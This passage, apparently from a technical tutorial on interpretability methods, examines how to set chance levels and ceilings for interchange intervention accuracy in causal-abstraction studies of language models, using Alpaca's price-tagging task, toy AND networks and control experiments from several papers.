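- Left Boundary has one Boolean variable, which records whether the price is above the lower bound. The output step then checks the upper bound.
- Left and Right Boundary has a Boolean variable for each bound and answers Yes if both are true.
- Mid-point Distance computes the middle of the bracket and answers Yes if the price is no further from it than half the bracket's width. The variable under test is the mid-point.
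- Bracket Identity stores the two bounds together in one variable and passes it to the output step, which checks whether the price lies between them.

All four hypotheses give the correct answer to every prompt, so Alpaca's ordinary answers do not distinguish between them. Wu and colleagues used Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that also learns how many directions to replace, and searched seven layers and a range of token positions for each hypothesis. The table gives the best IIA they found for each, using the best of three random seeds. The floors are the scores from replacing randomly chosen directions instead of learned ones.

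| High-level model | Best IIA | Floor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left Boundary | 0.90 | about 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Left and Right Boundary | 0.86 | about 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Mid-point Distance | 0.70 | about 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Bracket Identity | 0.72 | about 0.60 | 0.12 |

A replacement that carries no information about the bracket already scores about 0.60, so the best alignment for Bracket Identity, at 0.72, is only 0.12 above its floor. Left Boundary, at 0.90, is 0.40 above its own floor. Subtracting the floors therefore widens the gap between the two hypotheses, which strengthens Wu and colleagues' conclusion that Alpaca checks the boundaries and does not compute a mid-point or store the bracket as a unit.

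They explain the higher floors by how often the intervention flips the original label. In one pair from their appendix, the base has a bracket from 2.50 to 7.50 and a price of 1.50, so the correct answer is No. The source has a bracket from 3.50 to 8.50 and a price of 9.50. Under Left Boundary, the variable takes the value "above the lower bound" from the source. The base price is also below 7.50, so the label changes from No to Yes.

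The appendix doesn't give the labels under the other hypotheses, but we can work them out for the same two prompts. Under Bracket Identity, the base receives the source's bracket, 3.50 to 8.50. The base's price of 1.50 is outside it, so the label stays No. Under Mid-point Distance, the base receives the source's mid-point, 6.00. The price is 4.50 away, which is more than half the base bracket's width (2.50), so the label again stays No. An intervention with no effect would therefore fail this test for Left Boundary but pass it for the other two hypotheses, even though the prompts and the network are the same.

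### How the price-tagging pairs were chosen

The floors also depend on how the researchers sampled their pairs. Wu and colleagues generated a separate dataset for each high-level model, with 20,000 pairs for training and 1,000 for the final test, and new training data for each random seed. They do not report what share of the labels was Yes or what share of the pairs was changed. *Boundless DAS* (Wu, 2023), a tutorial that reproduces the Left Boundary result, also uses a function specific to the hypothesis to draw the pairs for measuring IIA, and a different function to draw the prompts for measuring task accuracy.

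We can still check whether simple random sampling would produce the reported floors. Suppose the bounds are drawn uniformly from all permitted brackets, the price is uniform between 0 and 10, and bases and sources are independent draws. The price is then above the lower bound 73% of the time, below the upper bound 73% of the time, and between the two 46% of the time.

Under Left Boundary, the label changes from Yes to No if the base price is inside its bracket and the source price is below the source's lower bound, with probability 0.46 × 0.27. It changes from No to Yes if the base price is below its lower bound and the source price is above the source's lower bound, with probability 0.27 × 0.73. These cases make up 32% of the pairs. By the formula for an imperfect network, a model with 85% accuracy would score about 0.62 if the replacement had no effect. For Bracket Identity, a similar calculation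 gives 38% changed pairs and a corresponding score of about 0.58.

The figure for Bracket Identity is close to the reported 0.60. The figure for Left Boundary is well above the reported 0.50, which would require about half of the pairs to be changed. Most likely, the sampler for the boundary hypotheses produced more changed pairs than independent draws would. The randomly chosen directions may also have altered the model's answer. Either way, the difference between 0.50 and 0.60 does not follow from the four algorithms alone, and a different sampler could have reversed it.

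Wu and colleagues also give a higher figure for guessing, 66% for always predicting the most frequent label. This figure appears in their description of a test on a LLaMA-7B network with random weights, and they don't name the high-level model that supplied the labels. Under the simple sampling above, the most common label would score 53% for Left Boundary and 54% for Bracket Identity, so the 66% must come from a less balanced set of pairs and isn't the chance level for all four hypotheses.

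The choice of chance level matters most for the weaker hypotheses. Measured from 0.66, the margin of Bracket Identity would shrink from 0.12 to 0.06. But Wu and colleagues describe the lower end of the colour scale inconsistently in the caption to their main results, once as a classifier that always predicts the most common label and once as the random rotation. The project page, Stanford NLP's *Scaling interpretability with LLMs* (2023), mentions only a "dummy classifier".

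### Counting only the changed pairs

One way to lower the floor is to leave out unchanged pairs, as Geiger and colleagues did in their 2021 study of a BERT model that judges whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. They took 1,000 examples that the model labelled correctly, which gives a million ordered pairs for each site and variable. They called a pair "impactful" if the intervention changed the output of the high-level model, and they computed the success rates in their heatmaps from impactful pairs only. Since the model labelled every base correctly, a replacement with no effect would score exactly 0.

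Geiger and colleagues also looked for the largest set of examples in which any two could exchange states, in both directions, with the predicted result. If all the examples in a set have the same value of the variable, no label changes, so even a site that has no influence on the output passes every test. They therefore accepted only sets with at least one impactful pair, meaning a pair for which the exchange should change the label. This safeguard is weaker than the one in the heatmaps, because the label can still stay the same for the rest of the pairs.

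*Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) applies the same remedy when the pairs are chosen, by matching each source with a base for which the predicted output differs from the original one. The score is then a "flip rate", the share of outputs that turn into the counterfactual label. (Rates of change in general need a baseline too. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, found that a language model changed 14.9% of its answers to medical questions when they swapped the patient's gender, but also 14.1% when they merely paraphrased a sentence.)

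A second advantage of counting only changed pairs is that, in two-answer tasks, a constant answer scores 50% however unbalanced the full set of labels is. This holds if bases and sources are drawn independently and the variable is independent of the rest of the input, as in the formulas above, because changes from False to True are then as common as changes from True to False.

When a task has only two possible answers, the label on a changed pair is always the opposite of the correct answer to the base. A replacement that reversed the network's answer every time, whatever the source, would therefore score 100% on changed pairs if the network answered the bases correctly. Testing it on unchanged pairs would reveal the problem, because it would fail all of them. The problem is smaller when there are more answers. In the three-way entailment task, for example, picking at random between the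 two answers that are wrong for the base would score 50% on changed pairs.

The remedy also favours replacements that carry over too much. In the AND network, the source's own answer is right on three of the four changed pairs, while replacing H1 gives the right answer on only two. In the Paris and Tokyo example, moving the whole state gives the right answer to every question about the country. Only the questions about language and continent, whose labels should not change, show that other facts moved as well.

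Accuracy on changed pairs is also harder to estimate when they are rare. If only 5% of the pairs are changed, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 50 of them. By Hoeffding's inequality, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 19 percentage points for accuracy on the changed pairs, compared with 4.3 for the full sample. A researcher can avoid this by generating changed pairs deliberately.

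*RAVEL* keeps both kinds of test and scores them separately. Its "Cause" score is the share of interventions after which the model gives the source's value for the attribute under test. Its "Iso" score is the share after which the other attributes keep their values. The benchmark's main score is the average of the two:

Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Iso).

A replacement that changes nothing scores 0% on Cause and 100% on Iso, if the model knows the facts and the two cities differ in them. A replacement that moves everything gets the reverse. Both average 50%. To score higher, a method has to change the right attribute while preserving the others.

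Equal weighting does not guarantee a floor of 50% in other tasks. In the AND network, the untouched base scores 50% under this weighting, always answering False scores 66.7%, and replacing H1 scores 70.8%. Whole-state patching, which outputs the source's own answer, scores higher than the alignment under test. It gets 75% because the source's answer is right on three quarters of the changed pairs and three quarters of the unchanged ones.

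## How searching for an alignment raises the chance level

Guessing, leaving the base alone and copying the source involve no learning, so the floors they give are too low for a trained alignment. In distributed alignment search (DAS) on Alpaca, the rotation matrix holds 16.8 million adjustable numbers, which Wu and colleagues fitted to the labels of 20,000 pairs. They also repeated the search at many sites and reported the best result. A search with this much freedom can beat the label-based floors even if the network does not use the hypothesised variable, so researchers have to compare its score with what the same search reaches when there is no such variable to find.

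### Choosing a direction in the AND network

The effect appears even with two neurons. Replacing H1 in the AND network gives an IIA of 81.25%, but H1 is only one direction in the plane of H1 and H2. Tilting the direction by one degree either way pushes one of the two exact ties over the threshold, which raises the score to 87.5% (14 of 16 pairs), the highest any single direction reaches.

We can also test a false hypothesis, in which V1 holds NOT p and the output is V1 AND q. The network can't be computing this, because it would then output True for (0, 1), which it doesn't. The label is again True for 4 of the 16 pairs, so always answering False still scores 75%. Replacing H1 scores 68.75%, but if we search all directions, we find some that score 81.25%, such as the one 52 degrees from the H1 axis on the side where H2 is negative.

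The search therefore raises the chance level from 75% to 81.25%, and the true hypothesis scores only 6.25 percentage points higher. These 16 pairs are the only ones that exist, so testing on new pairs can't reveal the problem.

Researchers can't try every direction in a large network, so they use controls to measure the search's effect. Each control removes something that a genuine alignment depends on.

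| Control | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Network, site and labels | Nobody trains the directions |
| Control site | Network, labels and training | The site comes too early to hold the variable |
| Untrained network | Architecture, labels and training | The weights are random |
| Arbitrary labels | Network, site and training | The network has no reason to give these labels |
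| New kinds of input | Network and trained directions | The test inputs differ from the training inputs |

### Random directions and control sites

For the Left and Right Boundary hypothesis, Wu and colleagues found an IIA of 0.83 at layer 10, token position 75. When they replaced the learned rotation with a random one, the score fell to 0.53. Scores at other positions also fell considerably.

Replacing a small part of the state after a random rotation usually changes the state very little. The squared difference between the source state and the base state is the sum of its squared parts along all d directions, and for a random rotation these parts are equal on average. Replacing k directions therefore carries over an expected k/d of the squared difference. Wu and colleagues found that each variable needed only 5 to 10% of the dimensions. A random set of that size would carry over only 5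 to 10% of the squared difference on average, so we would expect the network to usually give its ordinary answer to the base input.

The drop from 0.83 to 0.53 shows that the choice of directions matters. But the random directions were not fitted to the labels, so this control doesn't measure how much of the 0.83 a search could reach without the hypothesised variable.

Training at a control site does allow this. Wu and colleagues also ran the search at the token just before the first digit of the price. Alpaca processes text from left to right, so its state at that token cannot depend on the price. The token is therefore a good control for the boundary hypotheses, whose variables compare the price with a bound. It is a weaker control for Bracket Identity, because the bracket comes earlier in the prompt and the network could already be storing it there.

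### Untrained networks

Wu and colleagues also ran their search on a LLaMA-7B network with random weights. This network got almost every question wrong, but the alignments they found in its first layer scored between 0% and 69%, depending on the token. Always giving the most common label would have scored 66%.

At the sites that scored near 66%, the search found directions that moved probability towards "yes" or "no" without distinguishing between them. It could also find directions that moved probability to the unrelated words "dog" and "give".

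The IIA of the alignments from the untrained network fell to 0% on all of the study's robustness checks and in another untrained LLaMA-7B with a different random seed. In Alpaca, by contrast, Wu and colleagues trained an alignment on the bracket from 5.49 to 8.49 dollars. It scored 0.94 on that bracket and 0.95 on the bracket from 2.51 to 5.51 dollars. They concluded that the structure in the untrained network had arisen by chance, and they expect very large models to be more prone to this.

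Results from an untrained network may still understate how much a search can gain in a trained one. In the untrained LLaMA, the search first had to make the network output "yes" or "no" at all. Alpaca already does this, so a search for an alignment with a false hypothesis starts with an advantage there.

### Arbitrary labels

Changing the labels avoids this difficulty, because the researcher can keep the trained network. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) did this for 29 tasks on English grammar, using the Pythia family of language models. A typical pair is "The author near the senators", which should be followed by "is", and "The authors near the senators", which should be followed by "are". Each method in the comparison had to find one direction whose replacement would make the model switch from the base's word to the source's.

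For the control task, Arora and colleagues kept the two classes of sentence but replaced the correct outputs, "he" and "she", with the arbitrary words "dog" and "give". They then trained each method again. Selectivity is the effect on the original task minus the effect on the control task. Both effects are measured as changes in log odds, so selectivity is not a difference between two IIAs.

The table compares DAS with a linear probe, which provides a direction without using the model's output. Higher numbers are better.

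| Model | DAS, effect | Probe, effect | DAS, selectivity | Probe, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14m | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| Pythia-160m | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.93 | 3.27 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.48 | 3.79 |

In the largest model, DAS had almost three times the effect of the probe, but the probe had higher selectivity in every model with at least 160 million parameters. Arora and colleagues attribute much of the advantage of DAS to its access to the model's outputs during training. A random direction had almost no effect in any model (0.05 at most), so comparing DAS only with random directions would have hidden this.

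The same control would work for IIA. A researcher would train DAS on the "dog" and "give" labels, with the same number of pairs and directions, and report the IIA it reaches. A high IIA would show that training can connect the distinction between "he" and "she" sentences to any output, whether or not the network makes that connection itself. The site could still contain the original variable, since the control task keeps the two classes and the state may well distinguish them.

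### Alignments that fit any algorithm

DAS only rotates the state, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible function. The researcher converts the state into new coordinates, swaps some of them, and converts the result back into a state. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if nothing limits this function, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that meets five assumptions:

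- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different states in every layer.
- Every layer has states that lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task, so its ordinary answers are the same as the algorithm's.

The proof uses the alignment as a kind of lookup table. Since every input has its own state, the alignment function can give each input its own value for the swapped coordinate and its own values for the rest. Swapping between two different inputs then creates a combination that no ordinary input produces. The function can convert this combination into any state, so we choose one that leads to the counterfactual label. When an input is its own source, the swap changes nothing and the network gives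 its ordinary answer, so the theorem needs a network that solves the task.

In the AND network, the best possible score rises as we allow more alignments. In each case we swap one coordinate and score all 16 pairs.

| Alignments allowed | V1 holds p | V1 holds NOT p (false) |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron H1 only | 81.25% | 68.75% |
| Any rotation | 87.5% | 81.25% |
| Any invertible linear map | 100% | 81.25% |
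| Any invertible function | 100% | 87.5% |

An invertible linear map can use axes that are not at right angles, which lets it recover p and q exactly. Changing p then produces the state of an ordinary input, which the network answers correctly, so the false hypothesis does not score any higher. With an arbitrary function, the false hypothesis fails only when (0, 1) or (1, 1) is its own source. These two failures lower the score by 12.5 percentage points here, but with thousands of inputs such pairs would hardly affect it. The fifth assumption therefore does little to prevent high scores in practice, since even a network that fails the task could come close to 100%.

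The theorem shows that suitable functions exist, but not that gradient descent can find them. Sutter and colleagues tested whether it can by using small reversible neural networks as alignments. On the hierarchical equality task, they reached over 80% IIA in untrained networks with three layers of 16 neurons. They sampled the inputs so that each equality was true half the time, so the label-based floors were 50%.

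They also trained networks to use a known algorithm. One task was to compute "(A and B) or (B and C)", which is equivalent to "B and (A or C)". At the second layer of a network trained to use the first form, rotations scored about 100% for that form and about 75% for the other. With the more flexible alignments, the difference almost vanished. The same happened in a network trained to use the second form, where rotations had scored only about 65% for the first. A high score from a flexible alignment therefore did not show which algorithm a network had been trained to use.

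Sutter and colleagues found alignments with 100% IIA in language models that had not been trained at all. They used Pythia models from 31 to 410 million parameters and tested them on indirect object identification, in which a model has to name the person who receives something. In one example, the prompt introduces Juana and Kristi and breaks off after "Kristi gave it to", so the model should answer "Juana". The hypothesised variable records which of the two names is repeated. Even after full training, the two smallest models couldn't do the task, but the algorithm could still be aligned with them, less accurately.

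The training and test sets for these alignments shared names but no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested on different names, they could no longer align the algorithm with the untrained 410-million-parameter model. In the trained model, the flexible alignment still scored 100% on the new names, and a rotation scored reasonably well.

Another experiment shows that an alignment can fit its training pairs without generalising to new ones. Sutter and colleagues tested the hypothesis that a network solving hierarchical equality stores the identity of the first object. Their flexible alignment scored about 50% on test pairs. It scored over 99% on its training pairs when there were 1,000 of them, but no more than 55% when there were 1.28 million, probably because the alignment network was too small to memorise the larger set.

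### Restricting the alignment and testing it on new inputs

One response is to allow only linear alignments. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* does this and cites the result of Sutter and colleagues as a reason. The restriction rules out the lookup table used in the proof, and in the AND network it keeps the false hypothesis at 81.25% accuracy. The experiments also support it, because only the linear alignments distinguished the two forms of the "and/or" algorithm.

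But a linear search still needs controls. The search that reached 69% in the untrained LLaMA was linear, and Arora and colleagues found that DAS using just one direction had an effect in an untrained Pythia model. A linear search can also miss a variable that a network stores non-linearly, as some small recurrent networks do. Sutter and colleagues suggest linear alignments when there is reason to believe that the network stores the variable linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to balance an alignment's accuracy against its complexity.

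Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but dispute its importance. They compare it with arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, physical systems trivially implement computations. Geiger, Harding and Icard are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm even when the alignment is contrived, because the alignment still shows how to control the network in the way the algorithm describes. But they deny that every such implementation explains the network's behaviour, since a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs or after further training.

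Their example is a child who uses the same method to tell whether two shapes match and whether two faces match. If the child is judging sameness, we would expect the child to succeed with arrows too. If the child fails with arrows, the state we had found did not stand for "same" in general. The test with unseen names applies this standard to an alignment, and the untrained Pythia model fails it.

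Geiger and colleagues also give three conditions for saying that a state represents something. The state must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. Because of the last condition, a perfect fit is not always preferable. If a network occasionally treats two different objects as the same and gives the wrong answer, a more complicated algorithm that includes every such error would fit better. The simpler algorithm, with a lower IIA, lets us say that the network misjudged the objects, and it may predict more about new cases.

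They somewhat overstate how hard the contrived alignments are to find when they write that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. The networks did fail on the hypothesis about the first object's identity, but on indirect object identification they learned alignments that reached 100% accuracy in untrained models. Requiring an alignment to work on new kinds of input is therefore a stronger safeguard than relying on the difficulty of the search. This safeguard depends on which inputs are chosen, since new sentences with familiar names were not enough to expose the problem.

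### Picking the best of many scores

Even if nobody trains anything, the best of many scores tends to be too high. Suppose a researcher tests 100 sites, each with a true IIA of 0.50, on 1,000 random pairs per site. The measured score of a site with true value p has a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1000) ≈ 0.0158.

The largest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The expected best score is therefore 0.50 + 2.51 × 0.0158, or about 0.54. If every true value is 0.85, the standard deviation is 0.0113 and the expected best score is about 0.88.

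Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, give the exact formula for a similar problem, choosing the best of t prompts for a language model. They compare the winner with the best of t random classifiers. If F(k) is the probability that one random classifier gets at most k of n answers right, the probability that all t of them get at most k right is F(k)ᵗ. Subtracting F(k − 1)ᵗ leaves the probability that the best one gets exactly k right, so

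expected best score = (1/n) Σ k [F(k)ᵗ − F(k − 1)ᵗ],

where the sum runs over k from 0 to n. To use this for IIA, we would calculate F from the measured floor instead of from uniform guessing.

Searching raises the chance level much less when the test set is larger. With two possible answers and 100 examples, Yauney and Mimno calculate that the best of 10 random classifiers has an expected score of 0.575. With 1,000 examples, reaching that score takes more than 10,000 classifiers. In their experiments with 200 prompts, 255 results beat ordinary chance, but 56 of these did not beat the best of the random classifiers.

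The calculation suggests that selection was a minor factor in the price-tagging results. With a floor of 0.60 and 1,000 test pairs, we would expect the best of 100 sites to score about 0.64. Wu and colleagues found 0.72 for Bracket Identity, so selection alone does not explain that score. It could explain the 0.69 in the untrained LLaMA. If that test also used 1,000 pairs, 0.69 is two standard deviations above the 0.66 for the most common label, which is about what we would expect from the best of 25 sites.

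Scores at real sites are correlated, because neighbouring layers have similar states and researchers usually score all sites on the same pairs, so an unusually easy sample raises many scores together. If the scores of every two sites have a correlation of r, the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − r). With r = 0.5, the best of 100 sites would score about 0.53 instead of 0.54. The gain is also smaller when one site is truly much better than the others, because chance then rarely affects which site scores highest.

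Choosing the site on one set of pairs and scoring it on another, as Chang and colleagues do, removes this bias. This is why Yauney and Mimno apply their baseline to the scores used for choosing, not to scores on a separate test set. But testing on new pairs of the same kind does not correct for the flexibility of a trained alignment, as seen with the untrained Pythia models.

To measure the chance level after a search, researchers should run the same search on the control as in the real experiment, with as many sites, seeds and training steps, and report the control's best score too. Wu and colleagues searched seven layers of Alpaca but describe searching only the first layer of the untrained LLaMA, so the untrained model's 69% accuracy may be lower than a search of equal size would have found.

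## Whether task accuracy is an upper bound

Task accuracy is not a strict upper bound on the IIA an alignment can reach, though researchers often treat it as one. Wu and colleagues did so when they coloured their main heatmaps, with Alpaca's accuracy of 0.85 at the top of the scale, and they describe IIA as "constrained by task accuracy for the most part". But their best score for Left Boundary was 0.90. A valid argument does connect task accuracy and IIA, but its conclusion is much weaker.

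### Inputs paired with themselves

The argument has three premises:

- The high-level model gives the correct answer to every input.
- When the same input is both base and source, the replacement leaves the network's state unchanged, so the network gives its ordinary answer. The counterfactual label is the high-level model's ordinary output, which is the correct answer.
- An IIA of 100% over all pairs requires a match on every input paired with itself.

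A network with 100% IIA must therefore answer every input correctly, so a network that makes mistakes must have an IIA below 100%. The argument does not show that its IIA must be below its task accuracy.

We can calculate how far below 100% it has to be. With N inputs there are N² ordered pairs, and N of them match an input with itself. If the task accuracy is a, the network fails (1 − a)N of these self-pairs. If it passes every other test,

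IIA ≤ 1 − (1 − a)N / N² = 1 − (1 − a) / N.

With 1,000 inputs and a task accuracy of 0.85, the network must fail 150 of the million possible tests, those in which an input it gets wrong is both base and source, so IIA can be at most 0.99985. If each test has k sources, failure is guaranteed only when the base equals all of them, and the bound becomes 1 − (1 − a) / Nᵏ, where a is the task accuracy and N is the number of inputs.

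No stricter bound holds for every alignment. If we treat the previous section's false hypothesis, "NOT p AND q", as the task, the AND network answers two of the four inputs correctly, and the bound is 1 − 0.5/4, or 87.5%. An unrestricted alignment reached exactly that score in that section's test.

The bound also assumes that the test includes self-pairs. A random sample of 1,000 pairs from the million above has an 86% chance of containing none of the 150 failures, and in that case the argument places no limit on the score. The price-tagging task has about 250 million possible prompts if every amount has two decimal places, so a random sample of 1,000 pairs would almost never include a prompt paired with itself.

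### Other replacements that change nothing

The bound is stricter if different inputs have the same state at the site. Swapping the states of two such inputs also leaves the network's answers unchanged. If the variable has the same value in both, the label is still the correct answer to the base, so the test fails whenever the network gets the base wrong.

Suppose that a share u of the pairs has this property, and that the network's accuracy on their bases is also a. Then

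IIA ≤ 1 − u(1 − a).

The table applies this to a network with 85% accuracy.

| Replacements that change nothing | u | Highest possible IIA |
|---|---|---|
| None in the sample | 0 | 1 |
| Self-pairs only, with 1,000 inputs | 0.001 | 0.99985 |
| Pairs sharing one of ten equally common states | 0.1 | 0.985 |
| Pairs sharing one of two equally common states | 0.5 | 0.925 |
| All of them | 1 | 0.85 |

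Two inputs to a language model rarely produce identical numbers at the site, but the reasoning still works if the small differences don't affect the answer. A network that stores a Boolean variable cleanly would therefore be close to the two-state row. The bound equals the task accuracy only when no replacement changes anything.

### High-level models that predict mistakes

The first premise, that the high-level model solves the task, does not have to hold. Consider a network with H1 = p and H2 = q that computes OR by outputting True when H1 + H2 is above 0.5. If the task is AND, the network gets (0, 1) and (1, 0) wrong, so its task accuracy is 50%. The high-level model "V1 AND V2" has an IIA of 50% for each variable, while "V1 OR V2" has an IIA of 100% because it also predicts the network's mistakes.

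Wu and colleagues likewise note that a network's IIA can reach 100% even when its task accuracy is lower, if the high-level model explains the network's errors. For example, a network might compare every price with a lower bound that is 30 cents too high. An algorithm with the same shifted bound would predict all the network's mistakes. None of the four hypotheses about Alpaca predicts its errors, so Wu and colleagues expected only partial support even for the right one. They leave closer modelling of errors to future work.

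In the bounds above, a is the share of ordinary inputs on which the network and the high-level model agree. This equals task accuracy only when the high-level model is always correct.

A high-level model with no content can easily predict every mistake. Its only variable could hold whatever answer the network gives, so replacing the network's final state would always produce the predicted output. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, call this kind of hypothesis the trivial model. They trained GPT-2 Small until it added three numbers from 1 to 10 without mistakes. A variable for the complete sum had an IIA of 100% at every layer, but this does not show the order in which the network adds the numbers. Variables for partial sums, such as x + y, were only partly accurate in the middle layers.

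Pîslar and colleagues suggest that the network might be at different stages of the calculation for different inputs, so they combine several high-level models and assign each input to one of them. For example, a combined model could add x and y first when x is at most 3, add y and z first when x is between 4 and 6, and use the trivial model for the rest. They define the strength of a hypothesis as the share of inputs that it doesn't assign to the trivial model. Assigning more inputs to nontrivial models makes the hypothesis stronger but gives it more chances to fail.

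To build the combination, the method tests every pair of inputs in both directions under each candidate model. For each candidate, it starts with the inputs that pass the most tests and adds others while the average IIA stays above a chosen threshold. It keeps the largest group, then repeats the process with the remaining inputs.

They also tried this on a logic task with 64 inputs, such as "NOT (NOT X AND Y)". One hypothesis was that layer 10 holds X, and another was that it holds X after its own negation has been applied. When the required IIA was 100%, each hypothesis alone covered at most half of the inputs, while the two together covered 75%. Another combination covered 88%. When the required IIA was 80%, every single hypothesis already covered all the inputs, so the combinations had no advantage.

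GPT-2 Small solved both tasks perfectly, so these combinations describe variation in how it reaches correct answers. In principle, the same construction could also describe mistakes, by assigning the inputs a network gets wrong to a high-level model that makes the same mistakes on them.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, come closer to modelling unreliable behaviour. They studied how language models answer questions about lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea". Suppose the base question is what Tim loves. The source has the same people and foods in a different arrangement, with "Ann loves pie" in second place, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers replace the state at the last token, and the answer indicates what that state carried:

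- "jam" if it carried the position in the list, since Joe is second in the base
- "ale" if it carried the name Ann
- "pie" if it carried a pointer to the source's answer
- "tea" if the replacement had no effect

In lists of 20 such statements, position almost completely determined Gemma-2-2B's answer at the two ends of the list, but did so only about 20% of the time in the middle. Many of the other answers came from statements close to the predicted position. These answers would count as failures under a high-level model that uses position alone.

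Gur-Arieh and colleagues instead built a high-level model that mixes all three signals and predicts a probability for each answer. Its predictions agreed 95% with the network's probabilities. That figure measures the similarity between two distributions, so it isn't an IIA. It also covers the network's behaviour under intervention, where the three signals conflict, rather than its mistakes on ordinary prompts. But it illustrates how a high-level model can predict what a network does instead of what it should do.

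### Why the scores are often close

Task accuracy is not a strict bound, but several of the best scores for Alpaca were very close to it. The table shows Wu and colleagues' results for the four hypotheses and for variations on the prompt.

| Hypothesis and prompt | Task accuracy | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Left Boundary | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Left Boundary, bracket fixed at 5.49 to 8.49 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
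| Left Boundary, bracket fixed at 2.51 to 5.51 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Left and Right Boundary | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Left and Right Boundary, irrelevant text added | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Left and Right Boundary, answers "True" and "False" | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Mid-point Distance | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Bracket Identity | 0.85 | 0.72 |

Self-pairs can't explain this. With the bracket fixed, only the price varies, so there are at most 1,000 different inputs. At 94% accuracy, the bound from self-pairs would be 0.99994.

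A better explanation is that a replacement does not correct mistakes the network makes elsewhere. The OR network's mistake is in the final step, which combines the two values incorrectly. Replacing H1 puts the network in the same state as an ordinary input that combines p from the source with q from the base, so the network gives the same answer it would give to that combined input. The label is the correct answer to the combined input, so IIA is the network's accuracy on combined inputs. In this example, combined inputs have the same distribution as ordinary inputs, so the IIA for "V1 AND V2" equals the task accuracy of 50%.

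The same thing can happen in Alpaca. Suppose the base price is just below the upper bound, but Alpaca treats it as above. The site for Left Boundary only records whether the price is above the lower bound. If the source supplies "above the lower bound", the label is Yes, but Alpaca still answers No because the intervention doesn't correct its mistake about the upper bound.

Mistakes at the site itself behave differently, because the replacement removes the base's mistake and brings in any mistake from the source. If bases and sources come from the same set of inputs and these mistakes are unrelated to the rest of the input, the average error rate stays the same.

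We should therefore expect an IIA near the task accuracy when an alignment isolates the variable cleanly, although other values are possible. This explanation is only approximate for the price-tagging task, because a replacement can combine "below the lower bound" from the source with "above the upper bound" from the base, and no real price is both. This would happen in about 7% of pairs if the prompts were drawn independently, and we can't infer the network's response in those cases from its accuracy on ordinary prompts.

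High task accuracy doesn't guarantee a high IIA either, as the original AND network showed. Flexible alignments reached a high IIA even on networks that couldn't do the task.

### When the two are equal

Whole-state patching gives an IIA equal to the network's accuracy on the source inputs if the patched site is the last state before the output and the counterfactual label is the correct answer for the source input. In a language model, that site is the final layer's vector at the last token.

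*Whose Effect Is It?* proves that the IIA equals the task accuracy if the sources are a representative sample of the task. Everything after this site depends only on the replaced vector, so the network's output is identical to its output on the source. The result also holds for replacing the states at every token position of one layer, provided the base and source have the same length.

Replacing the states at only some positions doesn't guarantee the same output, and it can even have a larger effect than changing the whole input. *Whose Effect Is It?* measured the log odds of the source's answer in Pythia-410m on a task about the sentiment of film reviews. Replacing the layer 14 states at the adjective and the verb produced 120.3% of the change in log odds between the base run and the source run, and doing so at layer 15 produced 121.7%. Pythia-410m was the only one of seven models in which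 the effect exceeded 100%.

The relevant accuracy is the model's accuracy on the sources, so the choice of sources changes the score. Mueller and colleagues tested a variable for the final answer to multiple-choice questions. Whole-state patching had an IIA of 99% or 100% at the best layer in all five combinations of model and question set, including Gemma-2-2B on school science questions, where the model's ordinary accuracy was only 79%. The benchmark had removed the questions that the model got wrong. Without this filtering, whole-state patching at the final state would have scored about 79%, assuming the source questions were as difficult as the rest.

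### Keeping only correctly answered inputs

Many studies remove the network's mistakes before measuring IIA. Geiger and colleagues did this in a 2021 study of BERT, and Mueller and colleagues drop an example if the model gets either the base or the source wrong. Li and colleagues explain that the purpose is to separate failures of the interpretation from failures at the task. Task accuracy on the remaining inputs is 100% by construction, so a ceiling equal to task accuracy would also be 100%.

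When Wu and colleagues kept only the prompts that Alpaca answered correctly, the best IIA for Left and Right Boundary rose from 0.86 to 0.88. The pattern of scores across layers and tokens hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.99. The small increase makes sense, because Alpaca answered only 15% of the prompts incorrectly and the best IIA on those was 0.71. Weighting 0.88 and 0.71 by the shares of correct and incorrect prompts gives 0.85, close to the original 0.86.

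This result undermines the use of 0.85 as a ceiling. An IIA of 0.86 looks perfect against that ceiling, but the same hypothesis fails 12% of the tests on correctly answered prompts, where the ceiling is 1.00. Most of the original shortfall from 1.00 therefore remained after Wu and colleagues removed the prompts the model had answered incorrectly.

Some of the remaining failures may come from mistakes at the task, because the network can answer the base and the source correctly but get their combination wrong. In the OR network, filtering leaves only (0, 0) and (1, 1), which the network answers correctly. Exchanging H1 between them produces the states for (1, 0) and (0, 1), which the filter removed. The network fails both of these tests of "V1 AND V2" and passes only the two self-pairs, so the IIA is still 50%.

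Filtering also hides any disagreement between the hypothesis and the network on inputs without an intervention. An algorithm that solves the task incorrectly predicts the network's answer to every removed input. Mueller and colleagues leave explaining these failures to possible extensions of their benchmark.

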